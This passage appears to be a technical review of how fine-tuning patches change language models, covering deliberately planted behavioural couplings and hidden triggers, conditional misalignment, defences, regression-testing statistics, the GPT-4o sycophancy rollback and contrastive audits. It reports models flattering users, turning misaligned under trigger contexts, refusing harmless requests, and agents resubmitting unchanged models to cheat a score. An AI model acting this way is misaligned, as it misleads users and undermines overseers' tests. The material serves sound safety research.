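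In all of these cases, the link between the trained behaviour and the unwanted one already existed or arose by accident. In *Behavioral Couplings* (October 2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues created such links on purpose. They define a behavioural coupling as a relation between two behaviours in which training a model to show one also brings out the other.

Three invented characters have two behaviours each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien interested in quantum mechanics who wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends.

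Hahm and colleagues first trained the model on 1,000 documents about one character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, mixed with about the same amount of ordinary web text. This stage used next-word prediction, as in the model's original training. They then trained it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, for instance by naming the owl as a favourite animal. To test for the second behaviour, they asked the model ten questions, such as what its favourite tree was, and sampled ten answers to each.

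After both stages, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model (Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20B). It never appeared after either stage alone. For example, one model was trained on text about the character Ducky and then trained to explain science like a rubber duck. It began to urge users to let their friendships go, although a test between the two stages would have found nothing wrong.

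The link was also fairly specific. When Qwen learned a similar behaviour in the second stage, such as a love of eagles or an interest in chemistry, the unwanted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the behaviour in the documents. The table shows this result and three further experiments with the same model:

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
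| Second behaviour, after training on similar alternatives | 0% and 9% | 0% and 10% | 0% and 4% |
| Second behaviour, after written instructions to show the first | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| First behaviour, after training on the second | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Third behaviour, linked only through the second | 100% | 71% | 64% |

The second row shows that prompting the model to act as a rubber duck is enough to bring out the hostility to friendships, without further training. The third row shows that a coupling can work in one direction only. Training on Ducky's advice against friendships didn't bring out the duck style, perhaps because the training answers were in an ordinary style.

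The last row is about composition. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents. For Ducky, these linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates, and didn't mention rubber ducks. The researchers trained the model on both sets, then on the duck style alone, and it recommended whisky in 64% of answers. A model judge had checked every document and found none that described both the duck style and the whisky, so someone who searched the training data for a document linking the two would not find one.

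However, the documents were unusually explicit, because the instructions for writing them presented each link as an established fact. For Acaciawl, the instructions stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the low rates after training on cats and eagles may partly reflect what the model had read. Ordinary text seldom states such rules, and these documents would be a tiny fraction of a real training set. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings form under those conditions. They also calculated their margins of error by sampling answers repeatedly, not by retraining the models.

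When the model was trained beforehand to make the unwanted behaviour less likely, that behaviour appeared in 0% of answers for all three characters, and the wanted behaviour still appeared in at least 98%. But this method works only if the developer already knows which behaviour to suppress.

### Defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that don't require this knowledge. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't foresee every dataset, so the defence has to work on whatever the customer supplies. Their paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares several methods.

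The divergence penalty and the replay of harmless examples are familiar ways to reduce forgetting. LDIFS, a related method, penalises changes in the model's internal vectors. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to those vectors during training and removes it afterwards. The added direction already pushes the model towards evil, so training is less likely to build that tendency into the parameters. Inoculation prompting supplies the push through an instruction, "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which the company includes during training and leaves out later.

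Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to choose the harmless examples. They score each one by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{al}}$ is the loss of the ordinary model on the example's answer, $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the score. An answer with losses of 1.2 and 1.8 scores about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give the answer, so training on it pushes against misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model's other answers less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

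The table gives averages over the four bad datasets for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows how often the model still gave bad answers in the subject it was trained on. A high value is good because it means the defence doesn't stop the model from learning its task.

| Defence | Harmful answers elsewhere | Incoherent answers elsewhere | Bad answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
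| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless examples (5%) | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Selected harmless examples (5%) | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

The methods with the lowest rates of harm have different drawbacks. The divergence penalty keeps the model close to its old behaviour even when the task requires something new. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the signs for the four operations had swapped meanings. Accuracy was 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% or 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task that was also new to the model.

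Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning. Training on school maths raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the evil direction added, accuracy stayed at 66% or, at higher strength, fell to 38%. Random harmless examples did no damage in reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't try selected ones there. Kaczér and colleagues recommend using selected examples, which did no comparable damage on the algebra and Faroese tasks. The model trained with them still gave far more incoherent answers than before fine-tuning, when about 1% were incoherent. Each figure in the table, like the earlier rates, comes from one run.

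A more serious problem is that a defence may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 25.0% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in this format was still 22.3%. They call this conditional misalignment.

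In another mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After fine-tuning, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

Even training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the misalignment. Inoculation prompts can become triggers for it, as can prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning. Still, these defences often eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions and made it less frequent when a trigger was present. The hidden misalignment was also weaker when the model trained on its own replies or on examples that included reasoning.

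### Whether "I love Islam" is the same problem

The case for treating the religion example and these wider effects as one phenomenon has four premises:

1. The training examples fit more than one rule. Neutral sentences about religion fit both "religion adds no sentiment" and "religious words mean neutral". Warm replies fit both "be kind" and "don't contradict the user".
2. Training doesn't choose the rule that the developer had in mind. It favours a rule that lowers the loss easily.
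3. The same parameters process all inputs, so the rule also changes answers that have nothing to do with the patch.
4. Those answers didn't have to change, because the right answers there don't conflict with the training examples.

It follows that the wider effects are interference caused by an overly broad rule, just like the mislabelled "I love Islam".

There is some evidence for each premise. For the second, Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and others, who found that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in a model's parameters than becoming misaligned in only one subject. The toy classifier learned the shortcut for a similar reason, because the shortcut lowered the loss more than the correct repair did. For the third, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal vectors in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions.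 The table of defences supports the fourth, since with selected harmless examples the model kept the behaviour it had trained on and almost stopped giving harmful answers elsewhere.

The argument against treating these cases like the religion patch is that the rule has a different source. The religion patch shows its rule openly, since every sentence contains a religious word and is labelled neutral, but nobody could find a preference for acacia trees by reading 1,000 answers about owls. Those answers brought out the preference in a model that had read about Acaciawl, but not in one that hadn't. On this view, the patch only selected a character that the model had already inferred from earlier text, and that character is what spread. The toxic persona feature supports this view, because it could misalign the original GPT-4o before any patch. The remedy also differs, because a developer can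 think of "I love Islam" as a contrasting example for the religion patch, but would be unlikely to think of adding advice about bank robbery to a patch about cars.

This difference is real but may be one of degree. A word-level shortcut also relies on something the model learned earlier, which words are religious, but a persona is more abstract and has more behaviours attached to it. Something other than simple overlap between internal features may also link those behaviours. Hahm and colleagues could also bring out Quanquer's wish to conquer humanity by adding the direction for an interest in quantum mechanics to the model's vectors. The wish still appeared in up to 80% of answers when they removed the part of that direction that overlapped with the direction for conquest before adding it.

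Neither explanation fully fits conditional misalignment. The poisoned fish recipes taught the model something like a malicious character, but a shallow cue determined when it appeared, much as a religious word triggers the patched classifier's "neutral" answer. The model's use of the word "goblin" is even harder to explain by a persona. A playful character might well like goblins, but the model also used the word in conversations where nobody had asked for that character.

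The four premises are sound enough to call all of these cases interference. They don't help much in predicting how far the damage will spread, because that depends on what the model learned before the patch. If a developer trains a chatbot on flat, neutral sentences about religion, the same sentences might teach it to be flat only when religion comes up, or might strengthen a detached character that also answers a grieving user coldly.

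## Measuring regressions with prepared tests

Nobody can reliably predict how far a patch's damage will spread, so developers have to test for it. Software engineers use regression testing for this. After every change to a program, they rerun a fixed set of tests it passed before and look for new failures. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, point out that much of this routine doesn't apply to language models. Engineers usually test a program's parts separately, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with separate functions. A finished program should also pass all its tests, whereas even a good model fails some, and a new version usually fails different ones.

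### Comparing two versions item by item

The developer runs both versions on the same items and records which of them each version gets right. In an invented test of 1,000 items, the result might be:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 45 | 35 |

The old model got 920 items right and the new one 925, so accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.5%. But 40 items went from right to wrong. Researchers call these negative flips, and the 45 corrected items positive flips. The negative flip rate is

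$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\#\{x:\hat f_{\text{old}}(x)=f(x),\ \hat f_{\text{new}}(x)\neq f(x)\}}{N}=\frac{40}{1000}=4\%$$

where $N$ is the number of items. The positive flip rate is 4.5%, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates. Accuracy would have risen by the same half point if 5 items had improved and none had broken, or if 80 had improved and 75 had broken.

Published flip rates aren't always comparable, because they can use different denominators. Xie and colleagues divide by all items, as above. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old model got right, which gives 4.3% in this example instead of 4%. If the old model had got only 300 items right, their method would give 13% for the same 40 flips.

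### Slices and chance

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items are sentences about religion, and that 30 of these broke and 2 improved. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It ignores the items on which the versions agree. If $b$ items broke and $c$ improved, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If breaking and improving were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

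| Items | Broken | Improved | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 0.3 |
| 100 about religion | 30 | 2 | 24.5 |
| The other 900 | 10 | 43 | 20.5 |

For the sentences about religion, an imbalance this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. The statistic for the whole test is unremarkable because results on the other sentences clearly improved, which cancelled out the damage in the total.

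The statistic measures only the imbalance between the two kinds of flip, so it can be low even when a patch has broken many answers. For example, a patch that breaks 40 answers and corrects 40 others scores zero. The test also doesn't show whether the patch damaged those 40 broken answers or they changed at random.

The developer should choose the slices before looking at the results. Even then, with 20 independent slices and no real effect, the chance that at least one exceeds 3.84 is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Choosing afterwards makes a false alarm even more likely, because anyone who reads through 40 broken sentences will find something that many of them share, such as a word or a sentence length, and a slice built around that feature will look bad even if the flips were random. The developer can base the slices on the patch's subject, its words, its sentence patterns and the kind of reply it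 trains. If a suspicious pattern turns up later, the developer can write new sentences of that kind and test those.

Testing many slices also requires a stricter threshold. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of slices, and the religion result would pass even with thousands of them. In very small slices, the test can miss real regressions. If only five answers flip, all negatively, the exact version of the test still gives a probability of about 6%, so a slice needs at least six flips to reach significance at the usual threshold.

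Sometimes nothing in a slice breaks. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 100 tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested, so a hundred polite sentences about Islam don't show how often the model fails on angry ones.

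### Backward compatibility

Concern about individual broken answers came into machine learning from research on people who work with a model's advice. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) credit Bansal and others with observing that a more accurate model can still damage its users' trust if it makes errors the earlier version didn't make. They add that other software can also depend on a model.

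Their example is a finance department that checks receipts for fraud. A text-recognition model reads each receipt, and a separate program looks for known fake company names such as "G00gle llc.", spelled with zeros. Engineers then retrain the text-recognition model on more data, some of which has zeros mislabelled as the letter O. The new model is more accurate overall, but it may read the fake name as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the fraudulent receipt goes through.

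Srivastava and colleagues recommend two scores. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model keeps, or 880 of 920 (95.7%) in the invented test. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, or 35 of 75 (46.7%). The other 40 errors, more than half, are new and would surprise anyone who had learned to work around the old model's errors, even though the first score is high.

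The term "negative flip" comes from image classification. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained new models to agree with the old one mainly on images the old one had classified correctly, so that they wouldn't inherit its errors. Xie and colleagues brought the measure to language models. When they replaced a BERT-base classifier with the larger BERT-large, accuracy on a public duplicate-question dataset rose by 0.35 points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%.

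They also tried two remedies. One was distillation, a penalty for departing from the old model's probabilities, similar to the divergence penalties used against forgetting. The other was an ensemble, in which five new models vote on each answer. The table shows average negative flip rates over seven language tasks:

| New model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
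| BERT-base, trained again | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| BERT-large | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% |

The ensemble's success in the first row is surprising because its training did not use the old model. Voting mainly removes the effects of random differences between training runs, so many of the original flips must have come from those differences.

### The noise floor

A patch's flips are evidence of interference only if they outnumber the flips that occur without any intended change. Srivastava and colleagues measured this noise floor for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. They trained pairs of models to predict credit risk from the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random seed. Over 25 trials, the second model got wrong an average of 5.5% of the items the first got right. Since the models were about 70% accurate, that is nearly 4% of all items.

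The first row of the table above gives a similar figure for BERT-base, since there too only the seed changed. The rate varied by task, from 2.0% for sentiment in film reviews to 11.4% for a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also varied between pairs of models, with an average of 4.3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points on one paraphrase task. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a rate of at least 1.55% from a new seed alone, on tasks whose output is a structure instead of a single label.

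By these standards, the 4% in the invented test could be noise. But a short patch starts from the finished classifier, while these experiments repeated the whole fine-tuning, so a patch probably produces less noise. The developer can measure how much by repeating the patch training several times with unrelated examples. If these control runs break between 33 and 42 of the 1,000 answers, the 40 that the patch broke are within the normal range. If they break no more than 4 of the answers about religion, the patch's 30 are well above what noise produces.

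A single control run isn't enough, because similar sentences tend to flip together. Xie and colleagues used CheckList to build tests of 500 cases each for a paraphrase classifier. The old model, a BERT-base classifier, passed practically all the cases in these three tests:

| Test | Broken by one BERT-large model | Average over five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 42.3% | 77.0% | 26.2 points |
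| Vocabulary about people | 13.8% | 59.5% | 34.8 points |
| Active and passive (second version) | 90.0% | 95.5% | 4.8 points |

If the 500 cases flipped independently, the rate would have a standard deviation of about 2 points at most. For two of the tests it was more than ten times that, because a model tended to pass or fail almost all the cases in a test. So 500 sentences from one template are closer to one independent case than to 500, and if the developer counts them separately, both McNemar's test and the 3/n rule give false confidence. The figure of 24.5 for the religion slice is convincing only if its sentences differ enough from each other.

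A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so some replies may seem to get worse even when the model hasn't changed. If an unchanged model gives an acceptable reply 90% of the time, and the developer samples one reply before and one after, the chance of an apparent negative flip is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Over 1,000 requests, about 90 would seem to break and about 90 to improve. Sheng and Lu avoid this by always taking the model's most likely next word piece, which makes the answers reproducible. They also cite Cacioli (2026), who argues that repeated sampling is more reliable than a single comparison.

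Repeated sampling is closer to what users experience, but it takes many replies. For the invented Eid greeting, the share of acceptable replies fell from 97% to 80%. With 100 replies from each version, the margin of error on that 17-point drop is about 9 points. With 10 replies from each, the margin is about 27 points, so the drop could not be distinguished from chance.

### Updates to large language models

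Sheng and Lu counted flips in real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey. In each of the five updates they mainly studied, the new version failed at least 8% of the HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved. These were complete new versions, so the figures are weak evidence of what a small patch would break.

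The researchers also tried to predict which answers would flip. On multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, the new model's confidence was the best predictor. On harder maths and programming, differences between the two models' probabilities more often added useful information, but no signal worked best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. This makes it hard to replace item-by-item testing with a simpler signal.

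Other researchers have applied flips to parts of a larger system. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the queries whose results get worse when a developer replaces the component that finds documents for a language model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) deals with a system that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images. In that paper, a negative flip is a correct answer that the system now withholds, and the method sets its threshold for declining to limit these flips.

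*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Developers often switch such a judge to a newer version by changing the model's name in their code, assuming it will do everything the old one did. The paper found that some judgements got worse after such switches and calls the assumption "fundamentally flawed". So in a regression test, as with human graders, the same version of the judge should grade both the old model's answers and the new model's.

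### Neighbour prompts

General tests can miss a patch's damage because few of their inputs resemble the patched one. Neighbour prompts are test inputs written to resemble it. For the patch that corrects the model's answer to "I'm Muslim", the answers to some neighbours should change too, such as "im muslim" or the same sentence in French. A second kind uses related words but needs a different answer, such as "I love Islam". A third kind has the same sentence structure, such as "I'm furious", which the model should still label negative.

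In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for repairs that make a model refuse harmful requests. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 and sent those to eight open models. They then used an automatic classifier, a ranking by a language model and a manual review to select, for each model, 50 replies that gave usable harmful help. Each model has its own list of prompts because a prompt it already refuses needs no repair.

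For each failure, another language model writes 29 neighbours of the original prompt. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three with changed punctuation, three with spelling or grammar errors and one with upper and lower case swapped. The other ten are harmless; five keep the structure of the original request and five keep its key words. Canesse and colleagues then compute two scores: the share of the original prompt and its harmful variants that the model refuses, and the share of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse.

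Averaging the two scores would be misleading. A model that refuses everything scores 100 and 0, and one that refuses nothing scores 0 and 100, so both average 50. On Gemma 4B, a method that pushed the model towards refusal on every prompt scored 87.1 and 28.4. Its average of 57.8 is slightly below the unpatched model's 58.5, although the two behave very differently.

Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, which leave the parameters unchanged and alter the model's internal vectors while it answers. One of them, CAST (conditional activation steering), adds a direction associated with refusal only when the vectors for a prompt match a certain pattern. The table shows its effect on four models, with MMLU as the test of general knowledge:

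| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless neighbours answered, before and after | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1%, 82.5% | 98.6%, 82.4% | −3.44 points |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2%, 67.5% | 99.2%, 91.4% | −1.16 points |
| Llama 8B | 31.2%, 81.5% | 97.1%, 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2%, 58.5% | 98.8%, 76.8% | −0.52 points |

On Llama 8B and Gemma 4B, MMLU accuracy barely moved, but the share of harmless neighbours that the models answered fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points respectively. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have accepted both patches. The change in MMLU accuracy also shows only the net effect. On the full set of 14,042 questions, a drop of 0.07 points is a net loss of about ten correct answers, but many more answers could have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

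The opposite happened with AlphaSteer, another of the four methods. The share of harmless neighbour prompts that Mistral 7B answered fell by only 3.4 points, but the model's MMLU score fell by 10.3 points. So neighbour prompts can't replace a general test either.

The harmless neighbours also help identify what the patch has learned. With AlphaSteer, Llama 8B often refused harmless prompts because of their structure, but rarely because of their words. CAST had the same effect on Llama 8B, but words mattered more when it was used on Gemma 4B. A developer could use these results to choose contrasting examples for the next version of the patch.

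The scores depend on WildGuard, an automatic classifier that decides whether a reply is a refusal. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 other replies as refusals, so the real damage to harmless neighbours may be slightly worse than the table suggests. The 500 harmless prompts are also not independent tests, because they come in groups of ten around the same 50 failures. Drops of more than 20 points are too large for either problem to explain. But steering towards refusal is a blunt method, and Canesse and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned patches. They also don't say how to detect interference between many repairs made to the same model.

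### How large a loss a test can miss

Developers often reject any patch that significantly lowers a model's scores on general tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, mostly in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trained model was also given three tests of general ability: 300 MMLU questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one.

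The methods the researchers selected for the ten faults all passed the gate, but IFEval scores fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. Chen and colleagues explain that with so few prompts, the gate generally misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They say a pass rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. If rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results independent, all ten would fall by chance about one time in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because several share a starting model, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

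Every model answered the same 200 prompts, so comparing results prompt by prompt would have been much more sensitive. A 12-point drop is a net loss of 24 prompts, for which McNemar's statistic is 24² divided by the number of prompts whose result flipped. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, unless at least 150 of the 200 prompts flipped, which seems very unlikely. Even the 9.5-point drop would have been significant with up to 93 flips. This comparison could therefore have detected losses that the gate let through.

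The researchers also checked for side effects specific to safety training. In two larger experiments, agents tried to reduce ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Checks rejected a version if it became significantly worse on any of the ten faults, refused harmless requests more often, wrote incoherent text or showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. The check on the ten faults rejected only two versions of the smaller model and none of the larger.

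Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 versions rejected in the first experiment and 84 of the 90 rejected in the second. The smaller model's highest-scoring version had a safety score of 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too much. The best version that passed scored 21.6, so without the over-refusal check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful. However, the researchers measured over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations that they used for the safety score. These conversations probably contained few harmless requests of the kind that PatchBench tests, so the accepted versions may still refuse some of those requests.

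Repeated use also weakens a test. In a separate experiment, agents that could see their score on only one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes) removed 71% of the fault on that test. The same method removed 2% of the fault on one similar test and made it 12% worse on another, relative to the room for improvement. Some agents also resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the researchers found. A developer who tries many patches and keeps the one with the highest score benefits from the same luck unintentionally, and needs a second set of tests for the final choice.

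### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that passed its prepared tests, but had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

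Before the release, OpenAI had run evaluations of maths, programming, chat performance and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. The results generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, which it now calls the wrong decision.

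The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The test also relied partly on such ratings. If users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, that preference distorts both the training and the test. A larger test would then only have measured the preference more precisely.

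OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, and the changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. This resembles the invented case of three patches that are harmless singly and in pairs but together change the label of "I love Islam". OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but it had no test for the behaviour that had changed.

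OpenAI could have found a test for sycophancy without much trouble. Chen and colleagues measured it partly with a public test from 2023, two years before the update, and OpenAI says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI therefore missed the fault more because of the tests it chose than because sycophancy was hard to measure.

OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a fault that never appeared in 10,000 test conversations could still affect up to about 150,000 conversations a week under the 3/n rule. OpenAI expects its evaluations to keep missing some changes in tone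 or style, which people will notice only once the model is in use.

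## Searching for regressions nobody has listed

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. A developer can also look for regressions without knowing what they will be. Some methods search for inputs on which two models disagree, and others compare the old and new versions' written answers or internal vectors. Monitoring after release catches some of the remaining regressions, but usually late.

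### Inputs on which two models disagree

CoAlign, the method by Khani and Ribeiro, searches within one concept at a time. It starts from a handful of sentences that a user has labelled and then goes through these steps:

1. CoAlign trains a small local model on the concept's sentences alone.
2. It puts some of these sentences into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes similar ones.
3. It runs the local and global models on the new sentences and picks a batch for the user, favouring sentences on which the two models differ most.
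4. The user throws out sentences that don't belong to the concept and labels the rest.
5. CoAlign retrains both models with the new labels and returns to step 2, until a round adds no new examples.

In the pilot study, the global model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative. If the local model gave neutral a probability of 0.90 and the global model gave it 0.20, CoAlign would be 14 times as likely to pick this sentence as one on which the models gave 0.90 and 0.85, because it picks sentences in proportion to the difference. It would also be more likely to use the sentence in GPT-3's prompts, which leads GPT-3 to write more sentences like it. When the user labels the sentence neutral, as the local model did, retraining mainly changes the global model. Once both models label it neutral, the search moves elsewhere. The local model was wrong about "Alice is a radical Islamist", so in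 that case it had to change instead.

Labelling only the sentences on which the two models disagree saves work when failures are rare. Suppose GPT-3 writes 1,000 sentences, the global model is wrong on 20 of them, and the local model is wrong on 50 others. A user who labels sentences at random finds one error in the global model per 50 labels, while one who labels only the 70 disagreements finds one per 3.5 labels, and the other labels improve the local model. In one experiment, Khani and Ribeiro taught a model the rule that what holds for all cats holds for all small cats. The model began with 23.5% accuracy on this concept and 93.5% on its original task. Choosing examples by disagreement taught it the rule with fewer labels than choosing them at random, and its accuracy on the original task stayed constant.

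After the user finishes the religion concept, CoAlign repeats the search for every earlier concept, using the local models it has kept. Suppose the new global model labels "I love Islam" neutral, while the local model for "love X" still labels it positive. CoAlign shows the sentence to the owner of the "love X" concept, who confirms that it is positive, and the global model trains on the answer. This retraining may disturb the religion concept, so CoAlign has to check that concept again. Owners of concepts without new disagreements don't have to do anything.

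CoAlign treats the original model as one more user. It replays the original examples on which that model and the current one differ most. These examples already have labels, so nobody has to judge them.

The search misses false agreement, where the local and global models make the same mistake. CoAlign therefore sometimes shows the user sentences on which the models agree, though less often as the local model improves. This is a weak safeguard, because if both models are wrong on 1% of such sentences, a user who sees 20 of them has only an 18% chance of seeing an error. The error on "I love Islam" could remain without a "love X" concept to expose it.

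The search also depends on what GPT-3 writes. Khani and Ribeiro assume that GPT-3 can get from any sentence in the concept to any other through a chain of similar sentences. If it never writes sarcastic sentences about religion, CoAlign never tests them. A round of 50 sentences without a disagreement is evidence only about similar sentences, and even for those, the disagreement rate could be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule.

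CoAlign is also limited because it needs labels, and two chatbots can word their replies differently without either being wrong. Khani and Ribeiro suggest getting around this with a small model that judges replies, but it would still miss a cold reply to a grieving user unless someone had taught a concept about such replies.

### Contrastive auditing

Comparing whole answers requires no labels or concepts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit that compares a model before and after any change and lists differences in plain language.

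The audit groups a large set of prompts by subject, and both versions of the model answer the same prompts. For each group, a strong language model (GPT-5) reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A cheaper model then tests the hypothesis on answers to prompts that GPT-5 has not seen. It reads one answer at a time, without being told which version wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the old version.

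If the hypothesis is useful, the old model's answers tend to score higher. Pope and colleagues measure this with AUC, which here is the probability that a random answer from the old model scores higher than a random answer from the new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

As with slices of a test, some hypotheses will pass by luck, about seven of 135 at a 5% threshold even if the models are identical. Pope and colleagues limit such false discoveries with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the $M$ hypotheses by their p-values, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as good. It then finds the largest rank $i$ for which

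$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\times 0.05$$

and accepts all hypotheses up to that rank. With 135 hypotheses, the threshold is about 0.0004 at rank 1 and 0.015 at rank 41. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false, or two out of 41.

To test whether the audit finds known differences, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a Gemini model, but not the other, to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as a believer in Hinduism. They did this four times for each of 36 traits and looked only at hypotheses from prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the trait. This criterion is lenient because another model checked for matches and one match was enough. If that model wrongly matched 5% of hypotheses to the trait, 35 hypotheses would produce at least one match in about 83% of runs.

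A better measure is the share of prompt groups whose hypothesis named the trait, which averaged 65%. It was highest for wanting to influence the world, at 88%, and lowest for opposition to LGBTQ rights, at 10%, which the model rarely expressed even when told to. The test is still easier than a real audit, because an instruction to play a character can change almost every answer, while a patch may change very few.

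### Ten edited facts and a drift towards Albania

Pope and colleagues then audited three real changes to models. They used three sets of prompts: statements that reveal values and personality (Persona), openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete (BOLD), and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the number of accepted hypotheses, averaged over three runs:

| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
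|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten facts edited in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
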